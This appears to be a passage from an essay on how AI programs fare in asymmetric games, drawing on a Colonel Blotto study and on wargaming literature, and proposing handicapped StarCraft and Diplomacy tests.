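*A Genetic Algorithm approach to Asymmetrical Blotto Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2021) studied Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide their resources among several battlefields. Both sides learned by keeping and varying their most successful strategies. A player with 95% of the opponent's resources came out ahead by concentrating more heavily on the most valuable battlefields. With 85%, this no longer worked, and the weaker player could only try to limit its losses.

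The richer side could have used the poorer side's strategy and added a little everywhere, so its loss to an opponent with 95% of its resources shows that it had learned less well. The researchers suggest that the poorer side learned faster because its environment was harsher. Better play made up for a shortage of 5% but not 15%. These percentages come from one simple game, with no surprise attacks and no way to gain resources.

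Larger tests are lacking partly because ordinary self-play suits games in which both sides have similar forces. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) explains that if the blue side in a wargame has different units and aims from the red side, a program that has learned to play blue is a poor model of how red will behave. It describes StarCraft as fairly symmetric because, although the races differ, both players start with a similar base and the same objective. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) found few research environments for unequal games and little work on methods for playing them.

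A good StarCraft test would limit the program's speed and view, as DeepMind did, and train it to play from behind against programs that imitate people. Professionals would get larger and larger head starts against it, in workers or time, until they won half their games. Researchers could repeat the test with stronger programs to see whether the break-even head start kept growing or levelled off. Two-player StarCraft has no alliances, so researchers could run a similar test in Diplomacy, giving the program less territory than its rivals to see whether it could make up the difference by negotiating.
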